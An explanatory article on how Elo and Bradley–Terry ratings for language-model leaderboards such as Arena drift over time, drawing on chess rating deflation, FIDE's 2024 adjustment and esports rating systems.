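# Rating drift and comparability over time in pairwise leaderboards for language models

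## How pairwise ratings work and what comparison over time requires

A pairwise leaderboard ranks language models by comparing their answers two at a time. Two models answer the same prompt, a person or another model picks the better answer, and a statistical procedure turns thousands of these choices into one score per model. The best-known example is Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, where users vote without knowing which models wrote the answers. Its scores look like chess ratings, and the leading models now score a little above 1500. Comparison over time raises the question of whether a model that scored 1500 there in February and another that scores 1500 in November are equally good.

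Two ratings alone cannot settle a comparison over time. Pairwise ratings measure only the gaps between models, so a rating of 1500 is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, and only for the kinds of prompts and voters that produced the results.

### From results to ratings

The arithmetic comes from chess. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a system in which the gap between two ratings predicts the result. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, and a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, the player's expected score is

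E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of one half. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one. For language models, the expected score is a predicted share of votes, so a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of them. The expected score depends only on the gap between the two ratings. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) point out in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* that a player rated 2400 has the same expected score against one rated 2200 as a player rated 1800 has against one rated 1600.

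After a game, each player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how fast ratings respond to results. The regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, set K at 20 for most established players rated below 2400. With this K, a player rated 1500 who has an expected score of 0.36 against one rated 1600 gains 20 × (1 − 0.36) = 12.8 points by winning, and the opponent loses the same amount. If the higher-rated player wins instead, they gain only 7.2 points and the lower-rated player loses 7.2.

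The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve but takes the whole record at once. It gives each competitor i one fixed strength βi and sets

P(i beats j) = e^βi / (e^βi + e^βj)

The likelihood of a set of strengths is the product, over all recorded comparisons, of the probability that those strengths give to the result that occurred. In logarithms, with h equal to 1 if i won and 0 if j won, that is

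log L = Σ [ h log P(i beats j) + (1 − h) log(1 − P(i beats j)) ]

The fitted strengths maximize this sum. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for testing models with automatic judges, multiplies them by 400 / ln 10, about 173.7, to put them on the familiar scale. (The multiplier is 400 if the strengths are exponents of ten instead of e.) If A beats B in 64 of 100 comparisons, the fitted gap is ln(64/36) = 0.575, or about 100 points.

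At the best fit, each model's actual win total equals the total predicted by the fitted strengths. Elo moves ratings towards that balance one game at a time, while the batch fit solves for all the ratings at once. Elo ratings therefore depend on the order of the games. If two players start at 1500 with K at 20 and each beats the other once, Elo leaves the first winner at 1499.4 and the other at 1500.6, while a batch fit rates them equally. Elo's updates can, however, follow a competitor who improves or declines. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil write in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that the online, game-by-game score adapts to change but never converges, while the batch score converges on the true strength, if there is one, but does not adapt.

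A batch fit also gives relative ratings to models that were never compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the fit puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A would win 76% of the time. Most statements about models from different years depend on such chains. They hold only if a single strength per model describes its results against every opponent. Because the fit estimates all scores together, new votes between B and C can also change A's score, even long after the last vote on A.

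### The zero point

Adding 500 to every rating in the pool leaves the gaps between ratings unchanged, and so leaves every prediction unchanged. The votes therefore cannot determine the level of the scale, and somebody has to choose it. One way is to fix the average. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) centres Arena's scores on zero, while TTS Arena, a speech synthesis leaderboard, centres its scores around 1500, according to its *Ranking* page. The other way is to fix one competitor, the anchor, at a chosen number. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), Arena's method paper, sets the first model's strength to zero.

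The choice between re-centring the ratings and anchoring one model strongly affects comparison over time. Suppose three models are rated 1400, 1500 and 1600, centred on 1500, and a fourth enters 200 points above the best of them. Re-centring puts the four at 1325, 1425, 1525 and 1725, so the former leader drops 75 points even though it has lost no further votes. If the weakest model had been anchored at 1400 instead, the first three would have kept their ratings and the newcomer would be rated 1800.

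An anchor only fixes the zero point of the rating scale. If the anchor model's developer changes it without notice, every other score moves in the opposite direction to the change in the anchor's strength. An anchor also cannot guarantee that a 100-point gap reflects the same difference in quality this year as last year. No choice of zero can reveal an improvement that all competitors share because, as Ben-Moshe and Genesove note, rating differences do not change when all competitors improve equally.

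### Win rates against one reference model

Some leaderboards skip the web of pairings and compare every model with a single reference model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard work this way, with a language model as judge. A model's score is its wins plus half its ties, divided by the number of prompts. If the reference model sits at zero, a win rate q converts to Elo-style points by turning the expected-score formula around:

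R = 400 × log10( q / (1 − q) )

| Win rate against the reference model | Points above it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 64% | 100 |
| 76% | 200 |
| 90% | 382 |
| 95% | 512 |
| 99% | 798 |

Raising a win rate from 50% to 51% adds 7 rating points, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 122. If an ageing reference model loses nearly every comparison, the order of the top models therefore depends on a handful of prompts. A very strong reference model causes a similar problem. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as the reference and found that the strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat all the others on about 500 of 750 prompts. Those 500 prompts don't help rank the models that lost.

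In principle, the points also allow a change of reference model. If a model is 200 points above the old reference, and the new reference is 150 points above the old one, the model should be 50 points above the new reference and beat it about 57% of the time. This prediction can fail because preferences between models need not be transitive. For example, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. *JudgeArena* lists non-transitivity among the drawbacks of a single baseline, along with judges that favour their own answers.

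### How a vote on Arena becomes a score

A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the user picks one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The models' names then appear, and votes cast after that do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena also discards votes where an answer revealed the model's identity and votes from users whose voting pattern looks anomalous. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update, which announced the switch to this method from Elo updating, counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Arena shows some pairs more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair was shown. A further adjustment, style control, estimates how much length and formatting sway voters and removes that effect. Finally, the scores are rescaled. The version Angelopoulos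 and colleagues describe multiplies them by 400 and adds 1000, which they call "a purely cosmetic transformation". Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) policy, a public model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. Scores above that threshold still carry sampling error. On one text list, Arena gave a margin of ±4 points to a model with 99,520 votes and ±13 points to a model with 2,974 votes.

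Margins of that size matter at the top of the leaderboard. On the text list that Arena (2026) dated 22 November, built from 9.2 million votes on 427 models, the first ten entries span 26 points. Under the formula, that gives the first an expected win rate of 54% against the tenth. Drift of a couple of dozen points would hardly matter when comparing GPT-4 with its successors, but it is about as large as the gap between first and tenth place.

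### Shift, stretch and a change in what the votes measure

The mildest form of drift shifts every score by the same amount. The gaps between scores stay the same, and anyone who knows the amount can subtract it. In chess, the change is usually called inflation when the same strength comes to earn a higher rating, and deflation when it comes to earn a lower one. As an example of deflation, Ben-Moshe and Genesove estimate that a rating of 2000 after the pandemic matches about 2144 before it.

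A stretch changes the unit of the rating scale. If half of Arena's voters started clicking at random, a model that used to beat another 76% of the time would win only 63% of votes, and the fitted gap would shrink from 200 points to about 92, though neither model had changed. A single anchor would not prevent this, because it fixes one point on the scale while the distances around it shrink. Two fixed models with a known difference would reveal the problem. The English Chess Federation's rating formula includes a correction that can address both shift and stretch. It consists of a constant, which would undo a shift, plus a multiple of the player's old rating, which would undo a stretch, and it is usually set to zero.

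No such formula can correct for a change in what the ratings measure. Suppose model X beats model Y on 70% of coding prompts and 40% of everything else. If coding makes up 30% of the prompts, X wins 49% overall and sits 7 points below Y. If coding rises to 60%, X wins 58% and sits 56 points above Y. Each score is correct for its prompt mix, but the order of the models has reversed. Voters can also change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tracked Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024, across all such pairs, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. So voters can become stricter without changing a ranking, though this result comes from one site over sixteen months.

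### An old model on today's list, and an old list

The question about February and November involves two different comparisons. One is between an old and a new model on the same list. Arena added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and on the list of 22 November its high-effort version has 1503 points, while the newer Claude Fable 5.2 has 1502. Both scores come from the same fit, with the same zero point and rules, so voters should split almost evenly between the two models. The comparison can still be wrong because the older model received some of its votes from different people, on different prompts and against different opponents.

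In 2023, LMSYS rated the March version of GPT-4 at 1201 and the June version at 1152, a gap of 49 points, when the March version was no longer on the site. Users may have preferred the March version, but the mix of users or prompts might also have changed over the summer, and the March version had never been compared with the newer models. LMSYS brought it back to collect new votes, and its win rates held up after the first 1,000. Collecting new votes was the right test, but it is possible only while someone can still run the old model.

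The other comparison, between numbers published at different dates, is much less safe. On the first list that LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) published, dated 1 May 2023, a small open model called vicuna-13b led nine entrants with 1169 points. That December, GPT-4's June version had 1153. The pool and the method of calculation had both changed in between, so the higher number does not show that vicuna-13b was the better model. On the November 2026 list, where one fit covers both models, GPT-4's June version ranks 318th and vicuna-13b 393rd.

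Lists from February and November 2026 are more similar in method, but not identical. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that from 12 May the site also counted votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary one-model chats. These comparisons have longer and harder prompts with more coding, and Arena added two terms to the fit to correct for biases it had found in them. It also planned to add such votes going back to March, and warned that the scores of models active then might move slightly. A model's November score can therefore differ from the one recorded in February even if the model has not changed.

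People who use these ratings take roughly three positions on whether they can be compared across dates. The sceptical view is that ratings drift, so old numbers are not comparable with new ones. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) gives the example that a model rated 1200 today may not match one rated 1200 six months ago. Its objection that Arena's ratings depend on the order of games applies to Elo updating and no longer to Arena's batch fit, but its objection about a changing pool still holds. The opposing view is that drift is a problem for human players, who age and improve, but not for models with frozen weights. LMSYS gave this as a reason for fitting one fixed strength to the full history, but conceded that companies can change hosted models without notice. The third position is that scores become comparable only through deliberate linking. *JP-TL-Bench* does this by testing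 each new model against the same 20 frozen models with the same judge and prompts, and warns that scores from different major versions of that set are not directly comparable.

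## The case that ratings drift: chess and esports

Most of the evidence for the sceptical view comes from chess. FIDE adopted Elo ratings in 1970, and in 2024 it changed the ratings of about 350,000 players because they no longer predicted results well. The argument for that change applies to any open pool, which players keep joining and leaving. Each game moves points from one player to another, so a player who joins with too few points takes the missing ones from opponents. The skill that a rating of 1600 represents therefore depends on who has joined.

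### How newcomers move points through a pool

A newcomer might play at 1600 strength but start with a rating of 1400. The newcomer's expected score against opponents rated 1600 is 24%, but the actual average is 50%. With K at 20, each opponent loses an average of 20 × (0.76 − 0.50) = 5.2 points a game, despite playing at 1600 strength. The newcomer gains the same amount. The transfers shrink as the newcomer's rating rises, but by the time it has gone up 200 points, the opponents have lost 200 points between them.

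The opponents are now underrated, and their later games spread the loss to players who never played the newcomer. Someone of 1600 strength whose rating has fallen to 1590 takes about 0.3 points a game from a correctly rated 1600 player. Suppose the pool has nine players correctly rated 1600 and this one newcomer. Together they hold 15,800 points, and since all ten are equally strong, their ratings settle near 1580. A second newcomer of the same kind lowers the level to about 1564. The gaps between ratings are then correct again and the ratings predict results as well as before, but 1564 now represents the strength that 1600 used to.

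Improvement has the same effect. A junior who is correctly rated 1400 and improves to 1600 strength also needs to take 200 points from other players. Older players give points back as they decline, and so do newcomers who start too high, so a pool can stay in rough balance for years. It deflates when more players take points than give them back.

FIDE reduces the effect by setting K at 40 for new players and most juniors. The 1400-rated newcomer then gains 10.4 points in a game where an established opponent loses 5.2, which adds 5.2 points to the pool. But when two improving juniors with K at 40 play each other, one gains what the other loses, so their combined rating stays the same even though both have become stronger.

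Ken Regan, a computer scientist who investigates cheating in chess, describes an extreme case in *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023). Velpula Sarayu, a young Indian player, came to a tournament in Spain in July 2023 with a rating of 1845. Regan put her real strength at 2398, using a formula that starts from a player's rating in April 2020 and adds points for the months since. He estimated that each of her master-level opponents lost about 5 points by playing her, whatever the result. An older player who faced a dozen such opponents would lose 50 points or more.

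FIDE updated her rating ten times between December 2021 and June 2023, so it had not simply been frozen during the pandemic, and it went down slightly. Regan attributes this to her playing in India against people who were also underrated. A player who breaks even against opponents who are underrated by 400 points stays underrated by the same amount.

The figure of 2398 is uncertain, because another version of Regan's formula, which allows for slower average growth among teenage women, gives 2224. His estimates seem more reliable for whole tournaments. For 108 players at an open in Astana, the adjusted ratings averaged 2341, and a computer analysis of their moves gave 2347. For 98 players at Biel, the two figures were 2408 and 2383, respectively.

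### Favourites who score too little

In chess, this loss starts among low-rated players, where most newcomers enter, and reaches grandmasters slowly because they mostly play one another. Ratings therefore fall further at the bottom than at the top, which widens the gaps between them. Unlike an equal fall in all ratings, wider gaps show up in results, because favourites start to score less than their ratings predict.

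Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, looked for this in the standard (slow) games of the previous five years. In the final report on his proposals, *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024), he found that players with a 200-point lead scored 68%, compared with an expected score of 76% in FIDE's table. Under the Elo formula, 68% corresponds to a lead of about 131 points. The gap was wider at larger leads. Players with a 500-point lead scored about 85%, compared with an expected 96%.

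Sonas also compared how groups of players with different ratings performed against the same opposition. Against opponents rated near 1400, players rated near 1000 performed like players rated 1144, and players rated near 2000 performed like players rated 1731, so a 1,000-point gap in ratings was a 587-point gap in performance. The result was almost the same against opponents rated near 1800. Sonas tried eight or ten methods in all, and each showed that the real gaps between 1000 and 2000 were about 60% of the published ones.

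Comments by the grandmaster Bartłomiej Macieja led Sonas to test a less dramatic explanation. Juniors play better than their ratings because they are improving, and many older players play worse because they are declining. Juniors also tend to have lower ratings. Favourites would then score less than their ratings predict, even if all other players were rated accurately.

In his supplemental report (2023), Sonas therefore looked for an age range in which players neither gain nor lose rating points on average. Between 2015 and 2021, players aged 20 to 38 had expected and actual scores of 55.2%. He then compared neighbouring 200-point rating groups below 2000, using only games from 2022 and 2023 in which both players were in that age range. The lower-rated players trailed by 188 to 196 points on average and should have scored 25% or 26%. They scored 34%, which corresponds to a gap of about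 117 points.

He also worked down the list in steps, looking at each level for the players who scored 24%, the score expected of someone rated 200 points below their opponent. Against opponents rated about 2000, these players had ratings near 1700. Against 1700-rated opponents their ratings were near 1390, and against 1390-rated opponents, by a slight extrapolation, near 1000. Measured by results, the gap between 2000 and 1000 was therefore worth about three 200-point steps rather than the expected five.

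The age test addresses Macieja's point fairly well. When Sonas put the juniors and older players back in, the compression that best fitted the results rose only from about 38% to 42%. The effect of luck on ratings is harder to dismiss. Players near the top of any list tend to have had more good luck, so a published lead of 200 points overstates the average real lead even in a pool with no drift. Regan, citing work by the statistician Mark Glickman, treats a shortfall of this sort as unavoidable, and notes that the shortfall remaining after Sonas's correction was about the size Glickman's analysis predicts.

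Luck alone does not easily explain why the shortfall grew. Using the same age range, Sonas found that the compression needed was 32% for games from 2019 to 2021 and nearly 38% for games from January 2022 to March 2023. But many newcomers with only a few games each would make ratings noisier as well as lower, and that noise may account for some of the growth. The stretch is well established, but it is less certain how much of it comes from points flowing to newcomers.

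### The rating floor and the first rating

FIDE's first rating list, in 1971, had about 600 players and a minimum published rating of 2200. FIDE lowered this floor in stages, to 2000 in 1993 and eventually to 1000 at the end of 2012, which let in large numbers of amateurs and schoolchildren. A low floor does not distort ratings by itself, because a player correctly rated 1000 takes no rating points from opponents on average.

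Sonas mostly blames the formula for a player's first rating. FIDE calculated it from as few as five games, so one good or bad weekend could make the rating much too high or too low. From 2010 to 2013, players who started between 1100 and 1199 gained an average of 22 points in their next 15 games, while players who started above 2000 lost points. These errors roughly cancelled because 46% of first ratings fell between 1600 and 1899, and very low and very high ones were about equally common.

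From 2015 the errors in new players' first ratings no longer cancelled out. The lower floor had moved most new players to the low end of the scale, where the formula underrated them. The most common first ratings were now between 1000 and 1199, the range in which players gained the most afterwards. Around 2010 Sonas had suggested adding two imaginary draws against 1600-rated opponents to every newcomer's results, which would have pulled extreme first ratings towards the middle. FIDE's ratings commission thought the number arbitrary and did not change the formula.

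It is more disputed whether the loss had reached the top players by 2023. Sonas estimated total deflation at about 110 million points and argued that it extended to elite players. The number of players rated 2600 or more fell from 269 in November 2020 to 234 in October 2023. The number rated 2200 or more had stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 every January since 2010, although the number of lower-rated players had grown enormously.

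The grandmaster Michał Krasenkow objected to the proposal, pointing to the steady number of new grandmasters. Sonas agreed that the number had barely changed, at 54.5 a year in both 2002–2005 and 2016–2019. But he drew the opposite conclusion, because the number of players rated 2000 to 2399 had grown from about 44,000 to 66,000 between 2004 and 2019 without producing more grandmasters. Neither argument is very strong, because counting players reveals drift only if we already know how many should be that good. Many of the new players were also children who may never get near 2200.

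### The repair of March 2024

On 1 March 2024 FIDE gave every player rated below 2000 a one-time addition of

0.4 × (2000 − rating)

In March 2024, FIDE replaced each chess rating below 2000 with 0.6 times the old rating plus 800. A player at 1000 went up to 1400, a player at 1500 to 1700, and a player at 1950 to 1970. Players stayed in the same order, and anyone can use the formula to convert a February 2024 rating into its March equivalent. Tarjei Svensen's *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change* reports that the change affected as many as 85% of players and left close to 70,000 above 2000 untouched.

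FIDE made three rule changes at the same time. It raised the rating floor to 1400. It adopted the imaginary draws, now against two 1800-rated opponents, so a newcomer who scores 50% against five opponents rated 1500 starts at about 1586 instead of 1500. It also fully restored the 400-point rule, which players had been able to use only once per tournament since 2022. The rule treats any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400, which caps the favourite's expected score at 92%.

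Sonas did not expect the package to fix the problem completely. In simulations of games from 2022 and 2023, it closed about two-thirds of the gap between expected and actual scores. Ratings above 2000 were also too spread out, but he wanted to avoid affecting professional players and their titles. He said the most likely weak point was juniors who play mostly other juniors and trade points while they all improve. Chess Scotland deals with this by adding points to a junior's rating before it calculates the opponent's expected score, so two equally rated juniors who draw both gain points.

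Otto Milvang, a Norwegian arbiter and a member of FIDE's Technical Commission, argued in a 12-page response that the repair addressed the result of the problem but not its cause. He expected underrated young players to keep gaining points at the expense of established ones. He also argued that the higher floor would make ratings between 1400 and 1600 highly unreliable, because it splits a continuous population into rated and unrated players. Norway's own list had gone down to 600 until 2017, and Milvang wanted FIDE to remove its floor. In Sonas's simulations, however, deflation came back quickly when he left the lower range open.

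Milvang's point about countries matters more for comparability. The average rating was 1803 in Germany and 1298 in India, and he argued that nobody could tell whether this reflected a real difference in strength. Players in each country mostly play each other, so few games link the two rating scales and they can drift apart. A formula that treats a 1500-rated German and a 1500-rated Indian alike cannot correct this drift.

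### Ratings since the repair

Early figures suggest that the deflation slowed but did not stop. In *FIDE rating changes* (2024), the chess coach Vlad Ghita found that the 28,529 players who joined the list between March and October 2024 had an average rating of 1571. Newcomers in a similar period of 2023 had averaged 1331, which the repair formula converts to 1599, so the imaginary draws had apparently failed to raise the entry level. Ghita admits that the comparison is rough. The draws also give ratings to some weak players who would previously have fallen below the floor, which lowers the average. Over the same seven months of 2024, the average rating of players aged 20 to 38 fell by 3 points, and that of older players by 7.

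Ghita's *FIDE Ratings Revisited* reports that by June 2025 the average rating was falling by about a point a month, while some 3,500 new players joined each month and a cluster formed at the 1400 floor. Ghita interprets this as continuing deflation, which may be right, but the average and the rating needed to be in the top 1% also fall when correctly rated beginners join. A better test would be to repeat Sonas's comparison of expected and actual scores using games played since March 2024.

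Ghita's evidence on countries is more persuasive. He compared FIDE ratings with the Universal Rating System, which uses up to six years of a player's results at all time limits and gives recent games more weight. By that measure, players from Sri Lanka, India, Vietnam and Uzbekistan were among the most underrated. The Universal Rating System also uses FIDE-rated games, so it is not a fully independent check, but its ratings agree with what happens when players from different countries meet. Ghita lists roughly 20 Indian players rated below 2000 at a 2024 tournament in Sitges, Spain, and only one of them finished below their starting rank.

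FIDE has kept adjusting the rules. Players who dropped below the new floor became unrated, and a fault kept them off the list even after they had requalified. According to FIDE's *Recent changes in rating calculations* (2025), it reprocessed past results when it corrected the fault, and this may have slightly changed other players' ratings. From October 2025, FIDE also stopped applying the 400-point rule to players rated 2650 or more. With K at 10, a 2700-rated player gained 0.8 points for beating a 2000-rated player in September, but less than 0.2 in October. Macieja complained that such "ad-hoc fixes" undermine trust in the ratings, as Chess.com reported in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*.

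There are also new ways into the pool. The Swiss federation planned to end its own ratings in December 2025 and convert them into first FIDE ratings for players who had none. The averages of the two lists differed by only 9 points, so this merger should do little harm. An August 2026 proposal by World Chess and FIDE is riskier. It is for a two-year experiment that would turn online ratings into first FIDE ratings of at most 1800 (Das, 2026, *Better to keep them separate*). The grandmaster Arjun Erigaisi objected that online chess is a different game, with mouse slips and more room for cheating. According to World Chess's white paper, fewer than 1% of the world's players hold a FIDE rating, so the number of possible newcomers is very large.

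Top-ranked Magnus Carlsen's rating fell to 2804 in December 2026, its lowest since November 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). He lost almost 20 points in one event, so the fall is not evidence of deflation. The event was a "Fast Classic", and in 2025 FIDE had begun a pilot that counts some faster games towards the standard list. Players in the pilot's first events had 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, whereas players at this level ordinarily get at least two hours for 60 moves. A standard rating may therefore reflect a slightly different skill now than it did in 2010.

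### Inflation at the top and measures from outside the pool

For decades the complaint about chess ratings was that they inflate. Bobby Fischer's rating peaked at 2785 in 1972, far above everyone else's. In December 2026 Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura share second place at 2792. Either both are stronger than Fischer was, or ratings at the top have inflated. Game results can't show which, because Fischer never played either of them and is linked to them only through long chains of games involving other players.

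Computer analysis can measure a player's skill without relying on opponents' ratings. A chess program far stronger than any human evaluates each position and the move the player chose. Two simple statistics are the share of moves that match the program's first choice and the average loss in value when they do not. Regan scales that loss because a given error matters less when one side is already winning. His full model combines such information into an "intrinsic" rating, an estimate of the Elo rating typical of players who make moves of that quality.

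Regan, Macieja and Guy Haworth used this approach in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* (2011) and found no inflation. Since the 1970s, players at a given rating had made errors of about the same size. Growth in the number of strong players was enough to explain why more of them had reached very high ratings, so the higher ratings at the top seemed to reflect better chess. This broadly fits Sonas's later findings, because the problem he described grew after 2010, starting among the lowest-rated players. Regan wrote in 2023 that his measure and FIDE's ratings had agreed closely from 1970 through the 2010s.

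The two kinds of measure give different results for earlier players. Sonas's Elo-style ratings, which extend back to the nineteenth century, put Paul Morphy and Wilhelm Steinitz well over 2700, but the quality of their moves was below 2500 on Regan's measure. Both figures can be right, because Morphy was as far ahead of his contemporaries as today's best players are of theirs but played less accurately than they do. A rating based only on game results measures a player's lead over contemporaries but not the accuracy of their play.

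The engine measures also support the finding that ratings below 2000 had stretched. In 2011 Regan and Haworth found a linear relation between ratings and move quality, but they had few games from weaker players. With many more such games, the line bent at about 2000. One version of the measure implied that the range from 1000 to 2000 should shrink to 1335–2000, close to Sonas's 1400–2000. Regan gave only a range for the compression, 200 to 400 points. Krunic's *Interview with Ken Regan* (2024) also dates the problem below 2000 to before the pandemic.

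These measures also have limits. Modern players memorize long opening sequences prepared with the same kind of program, so some of their accuracy comes from preparation. Agreement with a program also isn't the same as perfect play, since the best programs agree with one another on only 75% to 80% of moves in Regan's tests. Regan calibrated his model on games from 2010 to 2019, so its numbers depend on the rating scale of those years. The model can be used to detect whether the relation between ratings and moves has changed since then, but not whether the original scale was right.

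### Resets and changing games in esports

Ratings in online games can also drift because the developer changes the rating system or the game itself, which happens less often in chess.

Microsoft's TrueSkill, built for Xbox games in the mid-2000s, gives each player an estimated skill and an uncertainty. Leaderboards show the estimate minus three times the uncertainty. In the standard form, a new player starts with an estimate of 25 and an uncertainty of about 8.3, so the displayed rating is zero. If the player then wins and loses as an average player would until the uncertainty shrinks to 1, the estimate is still 25 but the displayed rating has risen to 22, without any improvement in skill. The updates also don't conserve points, because an uncertain newcomer's estimate moves further after a match than an established opponent's does. This difference protects established players for the same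 reason that a K of 40 for juniors does in chess.

Minka, Cleven and Zaykov revised the system in *TrueSkill 2* (2018) to also take account of a player's experience, kills, tendency to quit, skill in other modes and membership of a squad. On past matches of the shooting game Halo 5, the new version predicted 68% of results correctly, against 52% for the original. Including experience helps with the newcomer problem, because a system that accounts for beginners improving with practice can raise their ratings without waiting for them to win points from other players. The higher accuracy shows that the ratings became better at predicting matches, but the test did not measure whether a skill of 30 means the same thing from year to year.

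Inactivity causes a different problem, because ordinary Elo treats a player's old rating as current even after a year away. In April 2023 Valve moved its game Dota 2 to Glicko, a system designed by Glickman in which a rating's uncertainty grows while the player is absent. Valve shows this uncertainty to players as "rank confidence". A returning player's rating then changes quickly until there are enough new results to trust it.

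Valve also reset the scale for Counter-Strike: Global Offensive in June 2022. It hid every player's rank until they won another match, then showed an adjusted rank. FIDE's repair also changed its scale abruptly, but FIDE published the formula, so chess players can still convert old ratings. Valve published no conversion, so the same rank may represent a different level of play in July 2022 than it did in May.

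StarCraft II itself changed in November 2015, when an expansion raised the number of workers each player starts with from 6 to 12 and cut out much of the slow opening phase. Aligulac, a site that rates professional StarCraft II players, has results from before and after the change. A player's rating could carry over, but it was based on games with openings that no longer existed. For its hall of fame, Aligulac measures how far players stood above their contemporaries instead of comparing raw ratings across years. This avoids much of the problem, but it doesn't show whether later players were better.

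### Which causes need players who improve

Fitting a model such as Bradley–Terry to all the games at once removes some of these causes, because players no longer exchange points. The 1400-rated newcomer has no starting rating in such a fit. They scored 50% against the 1600-rated players, so the fit rates them level with those players without taking points from anyone. Unequal K values no longer cause drift, and neither do players who retire with more points than they brought.

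A player's improvement can distort a batch fit more than it distorts Elo ratings. Suppose a player scores 24% against X in one year, improves by 400 points, and scores 76% against Y in the next. X and Y are equally strong and never play each other. A fit that gives the player a single strength for both years puts X 200 points above the player and Y 200 points below, so it ranks X 400 points above its equal. Elo would make a smaller error because it would update the player's rating in between. A batch fit avoids this error only if it lets strength vary over time.

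| Cause of drift | Needs players whose strength changes | Needs game-by-game updating |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers start too low or too high | No | Yes |
| Update rules create or destroy points | No | Yes |
| Players retire with more points than they brought | No | Yes |
| Players improve or decline | Yes | No |
| Groups of players rarely meet | No | No |
| The operator rescales ratings or changes the formula | No | No |
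| The game or its time limits change | No | No |

Any method has trouble comparing groups of players who rarely meet, because only a few games connect them. A batch fit uses all of those games together and can report a wide margin of error where there are few. But it does not account for a change in the game itself. If it were fitted to StarCraft II results from before and after November 2015, it would average a player's results in two different games into one rating, even if no player had learned or forgotten anything in between.

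## The case that fixed models escape drift

A language model's weights stay the same after release unless its developer changes them, so a model from 2023 should answer a prompt today as well as it did then. If so, Arena's scores should avoid much of the drift that affects chess ratings.

Chiang and colleagues made this argument in December 2023, when Arena moved from Elo to the Bradley–Terry model. The team had the whole record of votes and the weights of most models on the site, so it could fit all the votes at once and treat votes from May and November alike.

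Even with a batch fit, scores from different dates are comparable only if the zero point does not change, a single strength score predicts each model's results against every opponent, and the models themselves stay fixed.

### What the move from Elo to Bradley–Terry fixed

The team had trouble choosing K under Elo. A copy of its code on Hugging Face starts every model at 1000 and sets K at 4, far below the 20 or 40 used in chess. With K at 4, a new model whose proper rating is 1200 needs about 500 votes against equally strong opponents to get within 10 points of it. Even then, each vote between equals moves the rating 2 points up or down, and over time it is typically about 19 points away from its proper value. A larger K would bring new models to their proper ratings faster but make the ratings fluctuate more.

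Elo ratings also depended on the order of the votes. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) describes a demonstration in which processing Arena's votes in reverse order changed the Elo ratings substantially but left a batch fit mostly unchanged. Before switching to a batch fit, the Arena team shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders and computed Elo ratings for each. This gave stable scores, but the margins of error were too wide because they included noise from the Elo updates.

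Chiang and colleagues found that the old and new methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same ranking. The main improvement was in the margins of error, which narrowed for models with many votes and stayed wide for new ones. The team also began to list dated versions of hosted models separately. It had previously pooled the votes for the March and June versions of GPT-4, so a batch fit would have given the two a single strength.

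### The anchor

The code on Hugging Face uses LLaMA-13B, an early Meta model, as the anchor. After the fit, it adds a constant to every score so that LLaMA-13B gets 800. Arena later used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, as the anchor. Lists from that period show Mixtral at exactly 1114 points with a margin of zero. An estimated score always has some sampling error, so the zero margin shows that Arena had fixed Mixtral's score.

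Mixtral was probably a better anchor than LLaMA-13B. Both models have public weights, so no company can change them unnoticed, but LLaMA-13B received only 2,391 votes, compared with 73,505 for Mixtral. When the anchor has few votes, the uncertainty about its strength carries over to the level of every other score.

Neither anchor is in use any more. Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* (2026), a full copy of Arena's text list from 11 February, has Mixtral at 1198 ± 4 and LLaMA-13B at 973 ± 16. Arena's changelog has no entry from July 2025 onwards about a change of anchor, so a reader relying on it would not know that the scores had shifted. The top model on the February list scored 1505. The same votes would have given it 1421 with Mixtral held at 1114, or 1332 with LLaMA-13B held at 800.

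This affects comparisons between old lists and new ones. Twelve models have scores from both December 2023 and February 2026, and all twelve scores rose, by 92 points on average. Arena probably chose 1114 to continue its earlier scale, since it would otherwise be an unusual number to pick. If so, dropping the anchor explains 84 of the 92 points.

| Model | December 2023 | February 2026 | Change | Change minus 84 |
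|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1217 | 1313 | +96 | +12 |
| GPT-4 (June version) | 1153 | 1276 | +123 | +39 |
| Tulu 2 70B | 1105 | 1178 | +73 | −11 |
| WizardLM 70B | 1096 | 1185 | +89 | +5 |
| Vicuna 33B | 1093 | 1173 | +80 | −4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1069 | 1171 | +102 | +18 |

The last column shows the change that remains after subtracting the shift. It is modest for most of the models, and the December scores had sampling errors. The exception is GPT-4's June version, whose lead over Tulu 2 grew from 48 to 98 points, which no change of anchor can explain. By February 2026 that version had seven times as many votes as in 2023, and Arena had changed its scoring rules in the meantime.

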